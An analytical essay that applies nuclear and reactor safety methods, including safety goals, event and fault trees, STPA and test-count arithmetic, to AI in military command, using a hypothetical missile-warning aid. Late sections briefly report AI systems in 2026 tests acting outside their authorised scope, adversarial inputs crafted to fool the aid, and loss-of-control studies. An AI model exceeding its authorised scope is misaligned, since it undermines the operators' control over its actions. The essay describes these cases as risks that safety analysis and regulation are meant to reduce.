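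They call the result "safety revisionism". In safety engineering, a system is safe if it does not harm people or its surroundings, and a safety case has to show that the risk of harm is within an accepted limit. In AI, "safety" often refers to a model's alignment with human intentions, or to its capabilities. A developer can therefore publish a "safety case" that supports a much weaker claim than an engineer would expect. For the warning aid, evidence that the model follows instructions and refuses harmful requests would be almost no help in estimating how often it mistakes sunlight for a missile.

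Khlaaf and West also reject average human performance as a threshold, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. This seems right, since if every warning centre runs the same network, one unfamiliar pattern could fool them all at once, and an average over past cases would not reveal that risk. Comparing AI with human performance is still useful, because a force that never measured its officers without the AI would not know whether the AI had improved anything.

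The case against Khlaaf and West is that a military that waits for its AI to meet a high standard may lose to one that does not. A safety goal that counts only accidents leaves out soldiers who die because a rival's targeting is faster, and attacks that better warning might have deterred. The Department of War relied on this kind of reasoning in January 2026 when it declared that moving too slowly was the greater risk. Saltini and Pan expect states that believe they are at a disadvantage to accept more risk from AI if it could help them catch up.

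Khlaaf and West reply that lower standards would weaken American forces, because adversaries could exploit insecure models and unreliable ones would cause mistakes in the field. This is plausible, but whether it holds depends on the system. They also point out that Starr developed his methods during a real nuclear arms race, so competition does not force a country to abandon limits on risk.

The history of nuclear weapons supports them less than the history of reactors does. Earlier studies had guessed at public opinion, and then a Pentagon official set the warhead criteria. Military spokesmen were telling the public that an accidental nuclear explosion was "essentially impossible". Competition also delayed safety improvements. According to Weaver, improvements that engineers considered urgent routinely took years or even decades to get military approval and funding. The armed forces put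 off this work despite having a numerical criterion. In 1990, only half the stockpile had a safer design that engineers had first recommended more than two decades earlier.

The risk of falling behind is a legitimate reason to accept more risk in some functions. A force might reasonably tolerate more errors from a logistics planner to have it a year sooner. With the warning aid, it would have to explain what advantage justifies a greater chance of accidental launch, when many of the victims would live in countries that had no say. In either case, a developer or programme office should make the argument to whoever sets the goal and has no right to set the goal itself. Elected officials could choose the limit after the military had presented evidence on the harm delay would cause and engineers had estimated what was achievable. Secrecy is a poor objection to publishing the limit, since the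 Pentagon cleared the manual containing its one-in-a-billion limit for public release while keeping warhead designs secret.

### False alarms and missed attacks

A nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it and never at any other time, according to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*. These demands conflict, because any switch that prevents an accident might also fail when the weapon is needed. This is why the US Army objected in the late 1950s to an additional safety switch for missile warheads. Engineers eased the conflict by designing parts that fail safe. If fire or impact damages the switch that guards a modern warhead, the switch still blocks the arming signal.

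Weaver suggests using more fail-safe features in command and control, provided that legitimate messages still get through. That could work for the equipment that carries launch orders, since a damaged receiver that passes nothing on cannot start a war, although it could block a genuine order. A warning system has no equivalent safe way to fail, because a failure could make it either miss an attack or report one that isn't happening.

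The warning aid therefore needs one goal for false alarms and another for missed attacks. Its operators can choose how high its confidence score must be before it reports an attack. The illustrative figures below show three settings of the same software.

| Score needed for an "attack" label | False attack labels | Real attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 a year | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.80 | 1 a year | 1 in 200 |
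| 0.95 | 1 every ten years | 1 in 50 |

If the regulator limited only false alarms, the developer could pass by raising the score required for a report until the aid hardly ever reported anything. Suppose the regulator limits both kinds of error, allowing one false label a year and one missed attack in 200. Only the middle setting would pass. If the limits were one false label every ten years and one missed attack in 1,000, no setting would pass, and the force would have to find better data or do without the aid.

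The choice between settings depends on how likely an attack is. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 a year, moving from the lowest score to the highest would prevent 9.9 false labels and add 0.000019 missed attacks a year, or about 520,000 fewer false labels for each additional missed attack. If a crisis raises the chance to 1 in 10 within a week, the same move would prevent only about 100 false labels for each additional missed attack. Commanders would then have good reason to lower the score, but a crisis is also when leaders are most likely to believe a false alarm. A regulator should therefore fix both goals in advance for peacetime and for crises, along with the range of scores that operators may use.

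Some false alarms do more harm than others. For warhead accidents, the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator makes the permitted frequency ten times lower for each tenfold increase in the radiation dose. A regulator of warning systems could similarly accept a false label fairly often if the duty officer rejects it, a false report to commanders much less often, and a false report to national leaders only very rarely.

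The goal for missed attacks would vary more between countries. A state with submarines that could retaliate after a surprise attack can tolerate a missed warning better than one whose missiles would be destroyed on the ground. The second state will want a stricter goal, and its neighbours will bear part of the risk.

### Exceptions for military need

Peacetime limits on risk may not hold when there is an urgent military need, and British defence nuclear rules explicitly allow for this. Risk must always be as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that the operator has to take every further precaution unless the money, time or trouble involved is grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. The operator then judges separately whether the remaining risk is tolerable, given the purpose. The Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator recognises two "defence imperatives" that can affect this judgement.

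An operational imperative might allow a submarine to sail before its crew has finished an inspection. The risk must stay within normal limits, and no single line of defence against a serious fault may be weakened. The operator has to name the task, set an end date, explain why no other vessel can do it, and have a plan to fix the problem. A strategic imperative covers exceptional cases in which the risk exceeds normal limits, and a higher authority should then decide. Neither kind sets a precedent, and the inspectors can refuse permission if the argument is inadequate.

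These rules would be useful for AI because they make commanders justify an exception in writing instead of quietly ignoring the limit. Suppose the older display that the duty officer uses to check the warning aid breaks down during a crisis, and the commander wants to keep using the aid for two weeks while the display is repaired. The display is the officer's only independent check, so losing it removes a line of defence. The commander could not claim an operational imperative and would have to ask a higher authority for a strategic one.

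I would be reluctant to let that authority agree.

A crisis that makes a warning system urgently needed also makes a false alarm more believable and leaves less time to correct it. A submarine's reactor is different, because an urgent need for the submarine at sea does not make the reactor more likely to fail. American rules for nuclear weapons are a better model for warning systems. The Department of Defense permits deviations from its safety rules in an emergency, but nobody may ever use a nuclear weapon without a valid, authenticated order. A regulator of command and control could likewise allow exceptions for most functions but none to the requirement for an independent check on nuclear warnings.

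### Why a rate cannot justify an attack

The law of war limits how a safety goal can be used for conventional weapons. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and must not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. These duties apply to each attack, regardless of how well the tool that proposed it has performed in the past.

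Suppose a regulator allows the target-nomination tool to be wrong in 1 per cent of its proposals. At Maven's reported capacity of 1,000 recommendations an hour, that would permit ten wrong proposals an hour. An officer who approves one of them without making a feasible check cannot defend the decision by saying the tool was within its limit. A good overall record for the year does not compensate for an unlawful strike either.

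The error rate still matters to the officer's duty. If tests show that the tool is wrong far more often in crowded cities than in open desert, a commander who knows this has reason to demand more verification there. A regulator could use a maximum error rate to decide whether a force may use the tool. The legal review of new weapons would be a separate requirement, and the officer would still have to judge each target on the facts available at the time.

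## Estimating the risk of a particular system

Once an authority has set a safety goal, someone has to estimate whether a particular system meets it. Counting past accidents does not work when accidents are very rare. The United States has had nuclear weapons for about eighty years and has never launched one by accident, but at the usual 95 per cent confidence level that record is consistent with a yearly risk as high as 1 in 27. The limit Saltini and Pan suggest is 1 in 10,000,000. Probabilistic risk assessment is meant to estimate such small risks by breaking a rare accident into more common failures, estimating the probability of each, and combining the results.

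### From initiating events to a total

Analysts begin with the outcome they want to prevent, which for a reactor is usually damage to the core. They list the initiating events that could lead to it, such as a break in a pipe that carries cooling water, and estimate how often each one happens. As the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* explains, they then draw an event tree for each initiating event. The tree runs forward in time and branches wherever a safety system or an operator might succeed or fail. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence that ends in either a safe recovery or core damage.

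In a fault tree, analysts work backward from a single failure, such as the loss of backup cooling, to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. They use the tree to calculate the failure probability for one branch of the event tree. They then multiply the frequency of the initiating event by the probabilities along a path to get the frequency of that sequence, and add up the frequencies of all the sequences that end in core damage.

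### The event tree for the warning aid

Saltini and Pan sketch an event tree for nuclear command that starts with invented threat data. Redundant systems might correct the data, or human operators might check the source. If both safeguards fail, someone bases a strike recommendation on the invented data. Their tree has no numbers. The tree for the warning aid has a similar structure, and all its numbers are illustrative.

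The aid makes 200 assessments a year. In 1 of every 1,000, it labels something that is not a missile, such as sunlight on clouds, as an attack. That makes 0.2 false attack labels a year, or one every five years. The duty officer checks each attack label against the older radar display and misses 1 false label in 100. The whole duty crew then reviews the labels that pass this check and accepts 1 in 10 of the false ones. The crew's report goes to a conference of senior commanders, who accept 1 false report in 100.

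| Safeguard | Share it misses | False warnings stopped per year | False warnings remaining per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | | | 0.2 |
| Radar cross-check | 1 in 100 | 0.198 | 0.002 |
| Duty crew | 1 in 10 | 0.0018 | 0.0002 |
| Senior conference | 1 in 100 | 0.000198 | 0.000002 |

The result is 2 in 1,000,000 a year, which is 20 times the goal of 1 in 10,000,000. This calculation treats every false warning that the senior commanders accept as an accidental launch. A national leader might refuse to give the order, and if leaders refused 19 times out of 20, the system would just meet the goal. Nobody has evidence for such a figure, so a regulator should not count leaders' refusal as a safeguard.

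Each share in the table applies only to the warnings that the earlier safeguards have missed. These are likely to be the most convincing, so the crew may do worse on them than on false labels in general. Testing each safeguard separately and multiplying the results would underestimate the risk if one cause could defeat several safeguards.

The 1 in 100 for the radar cross-check could come from a fault tree. Suppose the check can fail in three ways: the display is out of service, the radar shows a false track in the same place, or the officer misreads the screen. Any one of these is enough for the check to fail, so they meet at an OR gate, where small probabilities roughly add. The display goes out of service only if its main and backup power supplies both fail. Those failures meet at an AND gate, where the probabilities multiply if the failures are independent. With illustrative probabilities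 of 1 in 25 and 1 in 20, the display is out 2 times in 1,000. Adding 3 in 1,000 for a false track and 5 in 1,000 for a misreading gives 10 in 1,000, or 1 in 100. Half the total comes from misreading, so a clearer screen could help more than a third power supply.

### Other causes and the size of the error

Analysts repeat the calculation for every initiating event they can identify. Suppose that the aid labels another country's research rocket as an attack once in 100 years, on average. The radar would show a real rocket, so the cross-check might miss the mistake half the time. If the other safeguards perform as before, this error adds 5 in 1,000,000 to the annual risk. It would be 20 times rarer than the sunlight error but contribute more than twice as much risk.

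The analysts must also avoid counting an event twice. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, gives the example of a reactor that loses its outside power supply, which also stops the normal flow of feedwater. The same accident could therefore appear in two trees. If the aid's 0.2 false labels a year already included research rockets, adding them separately would count them twice.

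Even a complete total of the warning aid's risk should take up only a share of the goal, because a limit on accidental launch covers all causes, including faults in launch equipment that have nothing to do with AI. As an early precedent, the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project's *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957) proposed a limit on accidental nuclear explosions from all causes and gave random component failures one-tenth of it, because human error seemed likely to cause most accidents. The fraction was based on what the study called educated guesses. If the warning aid also got one-tenth, its limit would be 1 in 100,000,000 a year, and the risk from the sunlight errors alone would be 200 times that.

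The same study objected to military requirements that covered only component failures, because they made weapons look safer than they were. A similar objection would apply to a developer who reported the warning aid's error rate but nothing about the people using it.

A single figure also doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* explains that the results are a range of values for each outcome. Analysts often produce this range with Monte Carlo methods, in which a computer picks a value for each uncertain probability, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times.

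Suppose each of the four probabilities in the warning aid's tree has a 90 per cent chance of lying within a factor of three of the value given, with errors that are unrelated and equally likely in either direction. If the probabilities follow a log-normal distribution, a common choice for such estimates, the result has a 90 per cent chance of lying within a factor of 3^√4, or nine, of its middle value. The risk then probably lies between about 2 in 10,000,000 and 18 in 1,000,000 a year. Even the low end of this range is above the goal, so the aid would still fail to meet it. The average of the distribution is about 5 in 1,000,000, more than twice the middle value, because a few very high results raise it. A safety goal should therefore specify whether it applies to the average, the middle value or the upper end of the range.

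### What the US nuclear surety programme requires

The US military already assesses its nuclear weapons in a similar way. Under the Department of Defense's surety manual, each weapon system or launch platform normally gets two analyses once enough design data exists. An unauthorised launch analysis looks for ways people could deliberately launch a weapon without valid orders. An inadvertent launch analysis looks for component failures and human actions that could cause an accidental launch, usually with a fault tree or probabilistic risk assessment. Both cover the whole weapon system, including its launch controls and support equipment, and the services must update them as the system changes. A review group uses the findings to judge whether the weapon meets the surety standards.

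The requirement allows either analysis to be purely qualitative, and the stated purpose is to make such a launch as unlikely as possible, not to show that its probability is below a limit. The manual's predecessor, the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon System Safety Assessments* (1996), listed probabilistic risk assessment as a separate technique and defined it as quantitative. The current manual mentions the technique's use to quantify the stockpile's safety only as something done in the past.

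The two analyses and the numerical criteria for warheads all seem to leave out launches that a president orders because of a false warning. A separate directive deals with the safety of nuclear command and control, but it is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether it covers such launches. If it does not, the Department of Defense could extend the inadvertent launch analysis to include false warnings. The department already has the reviewers and the rules for updating the analysis, but it would need new kinds of data.

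### Where the numbers would come from

Some of the numbers needed to estimate the warning aid's risk would be fairly easy to get. Logs would show how many assessments it makes, and maintenance records would show how often the older display is out of service. Developers could estimate the rate of false labels by running the aid on recorded sensor data.

Analysts would estimate the duty crew's error rate using human reliability analysis, which calculates the chance of a mistake from factors such as training, procedures and working conditions. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (2000) criticises reactor assessments for assuming that workers make far fewer mistakes than operating experience shows. Analysts would have the least evidence for the senior conference's error rate, because senior commanders seldom face a convincing false warning and exercises are a poor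 substitute.

These estimates are weaker for AI, partly because there are so few past failures to learn from. If a system produced one false label every five years, a force would record about four in twenty years, and would probably have replaced the software several times by then. Estimates are even harder to make for other uses of AI. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) decided against estimating the probability that a company loses control of its own AI systems, because there was no accepted way to break such an event into steps, no catastrophic case to count, and no mature test of how likely a model is to misbehave. For cyberattacks, by contrast, analysts have a standard list of attack steps and decades of intelligence.

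Researchers also disagree about how AI's opacity affects the case for probabilistic risk assessment. Saltini and Pan argue that opacity makes the method necessary, because engineers cannot trace a fault through a neural network as they would through a circuit. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, see opacity as an obstacle. The method assumes that analysts can specify most failure modes in advance, but language models in open-ended settings can fail in ways that hide the error.

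Saltini and Pan are right that analysts can treat a network as a single component with a measured error rate, as they would a pump whose inner workings they hadn't studied. This works only if the events in the test resemble the events in use. Suppose 198 of the aid's 200 yearly events are routine, with a false label rate of 1 in 2,000, and the other two are unfamiliar, with a rate of 1 in 20. The overall rate is still about 1 in 1,000. If a crisis then brings 40 unfamiliar events in a week, the aid will produce two false labels on average. Even if every safeguard works as well as usual, that week carries as much risk as ten ordinary years.

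An adversary makes the average error rate even less useful. The rate of 1 in 1,000 describes events that nobody designed to fool the aid. If someone finds a pattern that reliably fools it and uses that pattern deliberately, the error rate for those events is close to 1. With the illustrative figures, one such attempt adds a risk of 1 in 100,000, which is five times the yearly estimate. A capable adversary would also try to deceive the radar.

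A nuclear rival has little reason to provoke a launch against itself, but it might want to cause so many false alarms that the crew ignores a real one. A third party might want to start a nuclear war between the two countries. The frequency of such attacks depends on the attacker's intentions, which can change quickly.

Developers can look for these weak cases by red teaming, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-Sec of AIE* (2026), a presentation from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, warns that red teams for generative AI focus on the model instead of the whole system and do not connect their findings to real-world harm. A successful attack on the warning aid's model would matter much more if it also worked on the older display.

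In tests in 2026, AI systems from more than one developer acted outside their authorised scope. The warning aid is less exposed to this problem because it can only label events, but an AI agent with access to a military network could create initiating events that no analyst had listed.

One response is to stop asking for exact probabilities. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes a method for making structured estimates under heavy uncertainty. Jackson and colleagues, who include one of the method's developers, consider it robust. In their description, assessors trace paths from a system's capabilities to harm, place each risk in a band, and write down their assumptions. The method would suit an early screening of many functions, but it would be less useful for checking a numerical goal, because a realistic band for the warning aid might include both 2 in 1,000,000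 and 1 in 10,000,000.

### The argument over the Reactor Safety Study

Many of these doubts are older than modern AI. When the Reactor Safety Study appeared in 1975, the NRC's press release claimed that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. Members of Congress had misgivings, and the NRC appointed seven experts to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the study's probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that its margins of error were too narrow. They found thin data, some incorrect statistical methods, inadequate treatment of shared causes of failure, and calculations so hard to follow that outside experts could not review them properly.

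The industry's defenders accepted part of this. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study had most likely overstated the risk by a factor of 12, but also concluded that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

Lewis and colleagues were also concerned about accidents that the study had left out or dismissed. They were not convinced by its conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. They wrote that no set of trees can be mathematically complete, so analysts must instead give reasonable assurance that the missing sequences contribute little. That is difficult when the goal is 1 in 10,000,000 a year, because all the sequences they missed must together occur less than once in ten million years. One of the seven, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could give high confidence that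 the risk of a core melt was far below the limit set by experience. His doubt applies even more to accidental launch, for which experience alone cannot rule out a risk of 1 in 27.

Missing sequences can also make an estimate too high. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that the study did not account for people's ability to adapt during an accident, as operators had done at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant. Petrov improvised in a similar way when he judged that five missiles were too few for a real attack. An analyst drawing an event tree for the Soviet system would probably not have included that judgement.

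The reviewers still considered the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. Its main benefit was showing which kinds of accident mattered most. The Reactor Safety Study had identified disturbances in normal operation, small coolant leaks and human error as important contributors to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's priorities did not adequately reflect this.

In January 1979 the NRC announced that it no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable. Its staff could still use the method to compare accident sequences and designs, but could use absolute failure probabilities only where the data was adequate. Ten weeks later, the reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down after a disturbance, a small leak through a stuck valve, and operator mistakes. The study had singled out all three as contributors to risk, although one accident cannot validate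 its ranking.

A ranking can be useful for the warning aid too. On the illustrative figures, removing the duty crew's review would raise the risk tenfold, and removing the radar cross-check would raise it a hundredfold. These ratios are the same whether the aid mislabels 1 event in 1,000 or 1 in 50, because the rate of false labels changes the risk by the same factor with or without each safeguard. So a force that cannot predict the aid's error rate in a crisis still has good reason to keep the older display working. But the ranking depends on the initiating event. For a research rocket, removing the cross-check would only double the risk, and the crew's review would matter more.

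Comparisons can also help test the commitment that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use. Suppose that the force's previous software gave one false label a year, five times as many as the aid, but that the crew distrusted it and accepted only 1 in 50 of the false labels that passed the cross-check. The risk would be 1 × 1/100 × 1/50 × 1/100, or 2 in 1,000,000 a year, the same as with the aid. The crew's greater trust in the aid would have cancelled out the improvement in the software. A regulator who compared only the two programs' error rates would miss this effect.

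### Looking for unsafe actions instead of failures

Event and fault trees can miss accidents in which every component works as designed. System-theoretic process analysis, developed at MIT, is a way to look for such accidents without using probabilities. The US Army's aviation and missile safety office uses it to trace a program's outputs. The thesis *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021) proposes the method because the Pentagon's risk matrix overlooks hazards that nobody can quantify, which may then be discovered only after an accident.

 

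*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) divides the analysis into four steps. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, map the control structure, look for unsafe control actions (instructions or decisions that would create a hazard in some circumstances), and work out why someone might take each one.

For the warning aid, the two losses are an attack that arrives without warning and a nuclear launch based on a false warning. The most important control action is the duty officer's report to commanders that an attack is under way.

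| What goes wrong with the report | Possible explanation |
|---|---|
| The officer does not report a real attack | The aid gives an unfamiliar missile a low score, and the officer has learned to rely on the score |
| The officer reports an attack that is not happening | Headquarters asks about the aid's label, and the officer takes the question as independent confirmation |
| The officer reports before finishing the radar check | Commanders have already seen the label and want an answer |
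| The report stands after the officer discovers a mistake | No procedure exists for withdrawing it |

The second and third problems can arise if headquarters receives its own copy of the aid's label, even if no equipment breaks and everyone acts sensibly. The event tree omits this possibility because it assumes that senior commanders hear about an event only after the crew has reviewed it. The analysis leads to two requirements that a regulator can check without knowing any probabilities. Headquarters should not see a label until the officer has checked it, and anyone who receives a report must also receive and acknowledge any withdrawal of it.

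Analysts applied related methods to military warning and defence well before current AI. The bibliography of *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025) lists a 2006 conference paper on a system-theoretic hazard analysis of the US Ballistic Missile Defense System. *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination* (Pennington, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of the method to people working with autonomous systems. SEI combines a security version with wargaming for AI-enabled systems. Carlucci and colleagues tried the method on an imaginary AI company that uses a coding agent, and found that a sound intervention can fail simply because monitoring is too slow. A correct withdrawal of a false warning could fail for the same reason.

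Evidence that the method prevents accidents is harder to find. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a Google pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects that would probably have led to the prevention of at least four major incidents if they had been found earlier. This is encouraging, but the judgement was made in hindsight and concerns the reliability of an online service.

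The method also takes a lot of expert work, and Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to draw different control structures and find different hazards from the same sources. According to *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* (2025), the method can produce up to a few thousand requirements for something as complex as helicopter operations, and it gives little guidance on which to deal with first. It cannot show whether a system meets a numerical safety goal.

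A regulator should therefore ask for both kinds of analysis. Developers could use system-theoretic process analysis to find sequences such as the copied label, add them to the event tree, and use the tree to decide which to fix first. If the estimated total exceeds the goal, the developer should have to add safeguards or produce better evidence. A total below the goal should not be enough for approval, because a developer can reach it by assuming that people will perform better than they do. With the illustrative figures, the warning aid would meet the whole goal if the duty crew accepted only 1 false warning in 200 instead of 1 in 10. The regulator would need strong evidence that a crew with five minutes to decide could do this.

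## Writing performance requirements and testing against them

The risk estimate for the warning aid depended on assumed error rates. Before a regulator relies on such rates, it has to write them as requirements and test whether the system meets them. The NRC's *Background and Staff Guidance on Performance-Based Regulation* gives four conditions for a performance-based rule, and the parachute rule in its skydiving example meets them all. There must be something to measure (altitude) and an objective criterion (5,000 feet). The operator must be free to choose how to meet the criterion, and missing it must not in itself create an immediate danger. A skydiver falling at 120 miles an hour takes about 28 seconds to cover 5,000 feet, so there is time to open a reserve parachute if the main one is late.

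### Which command functions have a margin

*Guidance for Performance-Based Regulation* (Kadambi, 2002), the NRC's instructions to its staff, ranks the last condition above the others. A performance-based rule is justified only if people would have enough time to correct a failure before it became dangerous. In a pool of spent nuclear fuel, for example, this margin of time is how long people have after noticing that the water is warming before it boils. The margin must also be robust, meaning much larger than the uncertainty and normal variation in performance.

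The logistics planner meets this condition easily, because staff have days to correct a bad delivery schedule. The message router meets it only if a backup channel takes over within seconds. The target-nomination tool leaves an officer about a minute to catch an error, and nobody can reverse a strike.

In the illustrative figures, an officer who takes two minutes to check a false alarm from the warning aid has three minutes left before the five-minute deadline. That margin is reliable only if the length of the check varies little. If checks under stress took from one to six minutes, the slowest would miss the deadline. A missed attack leaves even less margin, because no label prompts the officer to check. The officer would notice the attack only by constantly watching the older display, so a limit on missed attacks needs to be paired with a prescriptive rule that someone must watch that display.

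A regulator can create more margin by acting on early signs of trouble. The NRC counts a reactor's unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation. More than 25 is unacceptable, but a fourth shutdown moves the plant out of the best of four colour-coded bands. Kadambi says operators therefore treat the fourth as serious, although it has little effect on safety. The warning aid gives a false attack label only once in five years, which is too rare to reveal a trend. Its regulator would have to count something more common, such as harmless events that score above 0.3. A higher-level measure gives the operator more freedom but gives less early warning, and the highest-level measure for nuclear command, the number of accidental launches, would give none.

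### Requirements for the warning aid

The table sets out five requirements for the warning aid, all with illustrative values. The last column shows how many trials testers would need, with no failures, for 95 per cent confidence. For calibration, it instead shows the sample size needed to measure a percentage to within five points.

| Quantity | Requirement | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| False-attack rate | No more than 5 in 100,000 harmless events labelled as attacks | 60,000 harmless events |
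| Missed-attack rate | No more than 1 in 200 attacks missed | 600 simulated attacks |
| Calibration | In each band of scores, the share of real attacks is within 5 percentage points of the average score | About 400 events per band |
| Response time | Label appears within 10 seconds for at least 99 in 100 events | 300 events |
| Loss of a sensor | Display reports the loss within 5 seconds at least 99 times in 100, and the aid misses no more than 1 in 50 attacks using the remaining sensor | 300 disconnections and 150 simulated attacks |

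The first limit comes from the event tree, where the risk was 20 times the goal. If the other safeguards stayed the same, the model's error rate would have to fall by a factor of 20, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20,000.

Calibration means that a confidence score matches how often the label is right. If the aid gives 100 events a score of 0.8, about 80 of them should be attacks. Calibration is hard to require because the match depends on how common attacks are. If the aid mislabels 1 harmless event in 1,000 and catches 199 attacks in 200, then 99.9 per cent of its attack labels will be right on a test set in which half the events are attacks. In service, with 200 harmless events and a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack each year, only about 0.5 per cent of its attack labels will be right.

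If the chance of an attack rises to 1 in 10 within a week during a crisis and the other events stay routine, about 96 per cent of attack labels will be right. If the same week also brings 40 unfamiliar events and two false labels, as in the earlier example, the figure drops to about 5 per cent. The aid's sensor data cannot show which of these weeks it is in, so the requirement should state the mix of events for which the scores are valid. It would also help to show the officer the strength of the evidence separately. In this example, an attack label is about 1,000 times as likely in an attack as in a harmless event, and intelligence staff would have to judge how likely an attack was before the label appeared.

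Regulators need several requirements because a single one can encourage bad behaviour. In Kadambi's hypothetical example, a rule that only limits how long components are out of service might lead a plant to cut back on maintenance. Similarly, if a regulator only measured how many hours the warning aid was running, a crew might leave it on with a faulty sensor.

### How many trials a requirement needs

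If a system's true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Testers can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below p once this chance falls to 5 per cent, which takes about 3/p trials without an error. Kadambi gives the example of a performance-based rule that requires an emergency diesel generator to be 95 per cent reliable. That allows 1 failure in 20, so 60 starts without a failure would be enough to show this with 95 per cent confidence.

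Showing that an aid meets the false-attack limit of 5 in 100,000 takes 60,000 trials without an error. At 200 real events a year, that many trials would take 300 years. A single error would raise the number of trials needed to about 95,000. Even an aid with half the permitted error rate would probably fail the test, because it would average 1.5 errors in 60,000 trials and have only a 22 per cent chance of making none.

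*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) found that, if assessors know nothing else about a program, one that has run for some period without failure has only about an even chance of running for the same period again without failure. Ten years without failure would therefore give the warning aid about a 50 per cent chance of ten more. Anyone who claims much higher reliability must already have strong evidence from another source, such as the design.

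The same year, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, examined software whose failure could kill people. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and showing that by testing alone would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli added that running several separately written programs together doesn't avoid the problem, because showing that the programs fail independently would take an equally impractical amount of testing.

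A regulator could reduce the number of trials by accepting less confidence, but at 80 per cent the warning aid would still need about 32,000 trials, or 160 years of real events. Relaxing the model's performance requirement would be more useful. A limit of 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 trials, but the other safeguards would then have to reduce the risk by the remaining factor of 20.

Testers can also choose harder events. In the earlier example, two unfamiliar events a year caused about half of the aid's errors. The aid would make about three errors in 60 unfamiliar events, whereas 60 events in the usual mix would probably include no unfamiliar ones. The regulator should set a separate limit for unfamiliar events, so that good results on routine ones cannot hide a weakness. Testing against even a modest limit of 1 in 100 would need 300 unfamiliar events, which would take 150 years to collect at two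 a year.

### What simulation can add

A simulator can produce 60,000 events in far less than 300 years. It is also the only practical source of attacks for testing, and it lets testers disconnect a sensor as often as they like. If the aid fails in a realistic simulation, the developer has found a flaw.

A simulation without failures is much weaker evidence. Suppose testers take 300 recordings of real events and vary the clouds, noise and timing until they have 60,000 files. If the aid's errors depend mainly on the original recording, a run without failures is closer to 300 successful trials than to 60,000, and it supports a failure-rate limit of only 1 in 100. A classifier can also pass every test case and still have defects between the cases, as ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a report written for Britain's civil nuclear regulator, illustrates.

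A simulator also cannot test for causes its designers have not thought of. A Soviet simulator built before September 1983 would have caught that year's false alarm only if someone had included sunlight on clouds. Suppose 1 real event in 1,000 is of a kind the simulator never produces, and the aid labels half of those as attacks. The aid's real error rate is then at least 5 in 10,000, ten times the limit, even if it makes no errors in the simulator.

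Testers can close some of this gap by running the aid on live sensor data without showing its labels to the duty officer. They could compare its scores on real and simulated events of the same type, and a large difference would show that the simulator was a poor guide to real performance. The live data would also provide 200 real trials a year, but none would be attacks, so the estimate of the missed-attack rate would still depend entirely on the simulator.

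### The Air Force's tests of planning tools

The US Air Force has published results from a series of experiments called DASH, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Developers get about two weeks to build AI tools for a command task, and the Air Force compares the tools' results with those of human crews. It said the tools in the first experiment, in the summer of 2025, made planning seven times faster without increasing mistakes.

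The second asked seven teams to build tools that choose the best available weapon for a target. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, an Air Force account by Henley, reports that the tools took less than ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as people working alone, and were about as accurate. In one case, only 70 per cent of a tool's recommendations were valid, though a single change to the algorithm would have raised that above 90 per cent.

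Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, was less positive in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). People took about 16 minutes to produce three plans and the AI took about eight seconds to produce ten, but some of the AI's plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as overlooking which sensor suits the weather. He said that two weeks was too short to build in all the necessary checks and that a real system would take longer.

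In the third experiment, teams from the United States, Canada and Britain tested tools that plan sequences of actions, taking account of fuel, timing, routes and risk. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that the best tools produced plans in under a minute, and that 97 per cent of these plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met the same standard.

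The difference is large, but it compares the best tools with typical human performance. The people were also working on a scenario that Air Force training does not typically cover, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff introduced effects such as closed airfields by hand. This limitation matters because the general's example from the previous experiment was a weather-related error.

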